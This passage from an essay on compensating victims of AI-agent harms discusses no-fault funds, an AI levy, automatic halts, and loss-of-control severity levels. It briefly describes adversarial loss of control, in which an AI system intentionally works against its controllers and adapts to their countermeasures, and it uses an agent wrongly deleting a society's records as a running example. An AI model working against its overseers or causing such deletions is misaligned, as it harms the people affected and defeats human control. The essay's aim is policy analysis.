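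Investors had sold shares at a penny, and the exchanges decided the same evening to cancel those sales. If the remedy had depended on finding a culprit, the investors would have waited almost five years for an arrest and then had to prove a causal link that specialists still dispute.

### Funds of last resort

An exchange can reverse a trade because it has a record of both sides. For an injury that can't be undone, such as a broken leg, the usual remedy is money, and a fund can pay it when there is no defendant.

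The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers who cannot be traced. Every company that sells compulsory motor insurance has to belong to the MIB and pay a levy, and insurers pass the cost on to their customers, including careful drivers. The current agreement for untraced drivers, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, dates from 2017.

To get compensation from the UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a victim has to show that a motor vehicle caused the injury on a road or in another public place, that nobody can identify the driver, and that the driver would probably have been liable. The MIB investigates the claim, and a victim who disagrees with its decision can go to an arbitrator. Passengers who knew that the car was stolen or uninsured normally get nothing. If the vehicle is unidentified, the MIB pays for damaged property only when somebody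 also suffered a significant injury. Without this rule, drivers who damaged their own cars could blame a vehicle that had driven away.

The scheme takes the place of the missing defendant, but it pays only if someone was at fault. It would suit a case in which a stranger's agent deletes the parish registers through a public form, though it wouldn't help the society if everyone had been careful. Other funds, such as the US vaccine injury programme, don't require claimants to show that anyone was careless. Under that programme, if a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme began paying claims in the late 1980s and is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

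The EU's new product liability directive allows similar schemes for damage from defective products but doesn't require them. If victims can't get compensation because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could help a person if a defective agent destroyed their family letters and the agent's provider has gone bankrupt. The history society would need its country to create a broader scheme because it is an organisation.

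### Proposals for an AI fund

Funds for AI harms have been proposed before. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, better known for the idea of "electronic persons", suggested compulsory insurance backed by a fund for damage that no policy covers. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users could pay into it. The Parliament left open whether they should pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or regularly during its life, and whether there should be one fund or one for each type of robot. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended funds for victims who have a valid claim but can't collect. The Commission did not go on to propose a general fund.

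The levy could be small. Suppose that 10 million agents are in use, that one in 10,000 causes a loss each year for which the victim can't find anyone to pay, and that the average loss is $5,000. The fund would pay out $5 million a year for 1,000 losses, or 50 cents per agent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.

A levy on companies that host models would miss people who run downloaded models at home. That is unfair to the companies that pay, but the fund could still compensate victims, just as the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers who may not have contributed to it.

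Deciding who qualifies would be harder. A car usually leaves marks that show a vehicle was involved, but a deletion request from an AI agent can look exactly like one from a person. If the fund covered only harm by AI, the history society would face the attribution problem again, because it would have to prove that an agent had sent the request. A fund that covered a type of loss, such as any deletion through the storage company's public form, would avoid this problem. It would also attract claims from people who had deleted their own files, so it would need limits like the MIB's rule on damaged property.

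### Halts for accidental loss of control

Halts could also limit far larger incidents. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to control it. An accidental loss can occur without that intention, when agents interact too fast for people to supervise, as in a flash crash, or when people grow more dependent on AI over years.

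Accidental and adversarial cases call for different responses. In an accidental case, the danger should subside once someone disconnects the systems from each other, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic halts that operators can quickly reset. An adversarial system may adapt to whatever people do, so they would have to escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they had confirmed that the threat was over.

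The main reason to arrange halts in advance is speed, since a committee can't convene in the time it took share prices to collapse. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have automatic cut-offs, so the idea is familiar and, in Gruetzemacher's view, would meet little political resistance. An operator can install a cut-off without predicting what will go wrong, as long as the failure will change something measurable.

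That condition is easier to meet in a market, which has a price, than among thousands of agents doing different jobs. The storage company could count deletions, but no single number would show that agents in several industries were jointly causing harm. Slow dependence, which Gruetzemacher classes as accidental, is harder still, because a device that detects sudden movements would never respond to it. False alarms are another limit, because stopping the agents that run a hospital's supplies could hurt patients. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic halts are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns.

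People can halt a system without knowing whether it was intentionally working against them, but they need to know before they reconnect it.

### Losses too large to compensate

Compensation works only up to a certain scale of harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. The mildest, which they call deviation, causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty. Strict loss of control is the extreme, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

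A fund can deal with the mildest kind of incident. If the fund with the 50-cent levy saved everything it collected for 20 years, it would have $100 million. After a bounded incident that did $10 billion of damage, it could pay victims one cent for each dollar lost. Raising the levy afterwards might not help, because the companies that contribute could be among the victims.

A government can help fund compensation. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the plant's owner could not meet the claims, so Japan created a public body to advance the money. Payments have since passed 10 trillion yen. But this depended on Japan still having a working government, banks that could transfer the money, and records of who had lived where. An incident that disabled those institutions would harm both the claimants and the bodies meant to judge their claims.

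Money for the worst cases is therefore better spent beforehand, on halts, backups and emergency plans. Stix and colleagues recommend plans that are easy to carry out. They argue that such plans would be necessary even if developers learned to give AI systems the right goals, because an ordinary malfunction could still cause a disaster.

### Deterrence and the wish for an explanation

If a fund pays for the damage, the people who might cause it have less reason to be careful. Quebec's experience supports this worry. In 1978, the province replaced lawsuits over road injuries with payments regardless of fault. The economist Marc Gaudry later found that deaths and injuries had risen, and attributed much of the increase to insurance premiums that were no higher for dangerous drivers than for safe ones.

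That explanation points to how a scheme collects its money. Like an insurer, a fund for AI harms could charge more for riskier agents and recover what it had paid from whoever turned out to be at fault. Canceling trades in 2010 did not protect Sarao from prosecution. The European Parliament's 2017 suggestion also included limiting the liability of companies that contributed to the fund. That would weaken deterrence more, because a company that had reached its limit would have no financial reason to prevent further damage.

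A payment also doesn't tell victims what happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government set up a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Claimants had to give up most rights to sue, and about 97% of the families of the dead accepted. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield studied how people made this choice. Many described a lawsuit as a way to get information, make somebody answer for what had happened and bring about change, and they found it painful to exchange that for money.

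Much of the difficulty came from the condition attached to the payment, and a fund for AI harms need not impose it. A separate, independent inquiry could investigate the causes and publish its findings, as the regulators did after the Flash Crash. The history society could then accept a payment for its lost scans and still ask the museum's director why nobody had contacted the society before the agent started work.
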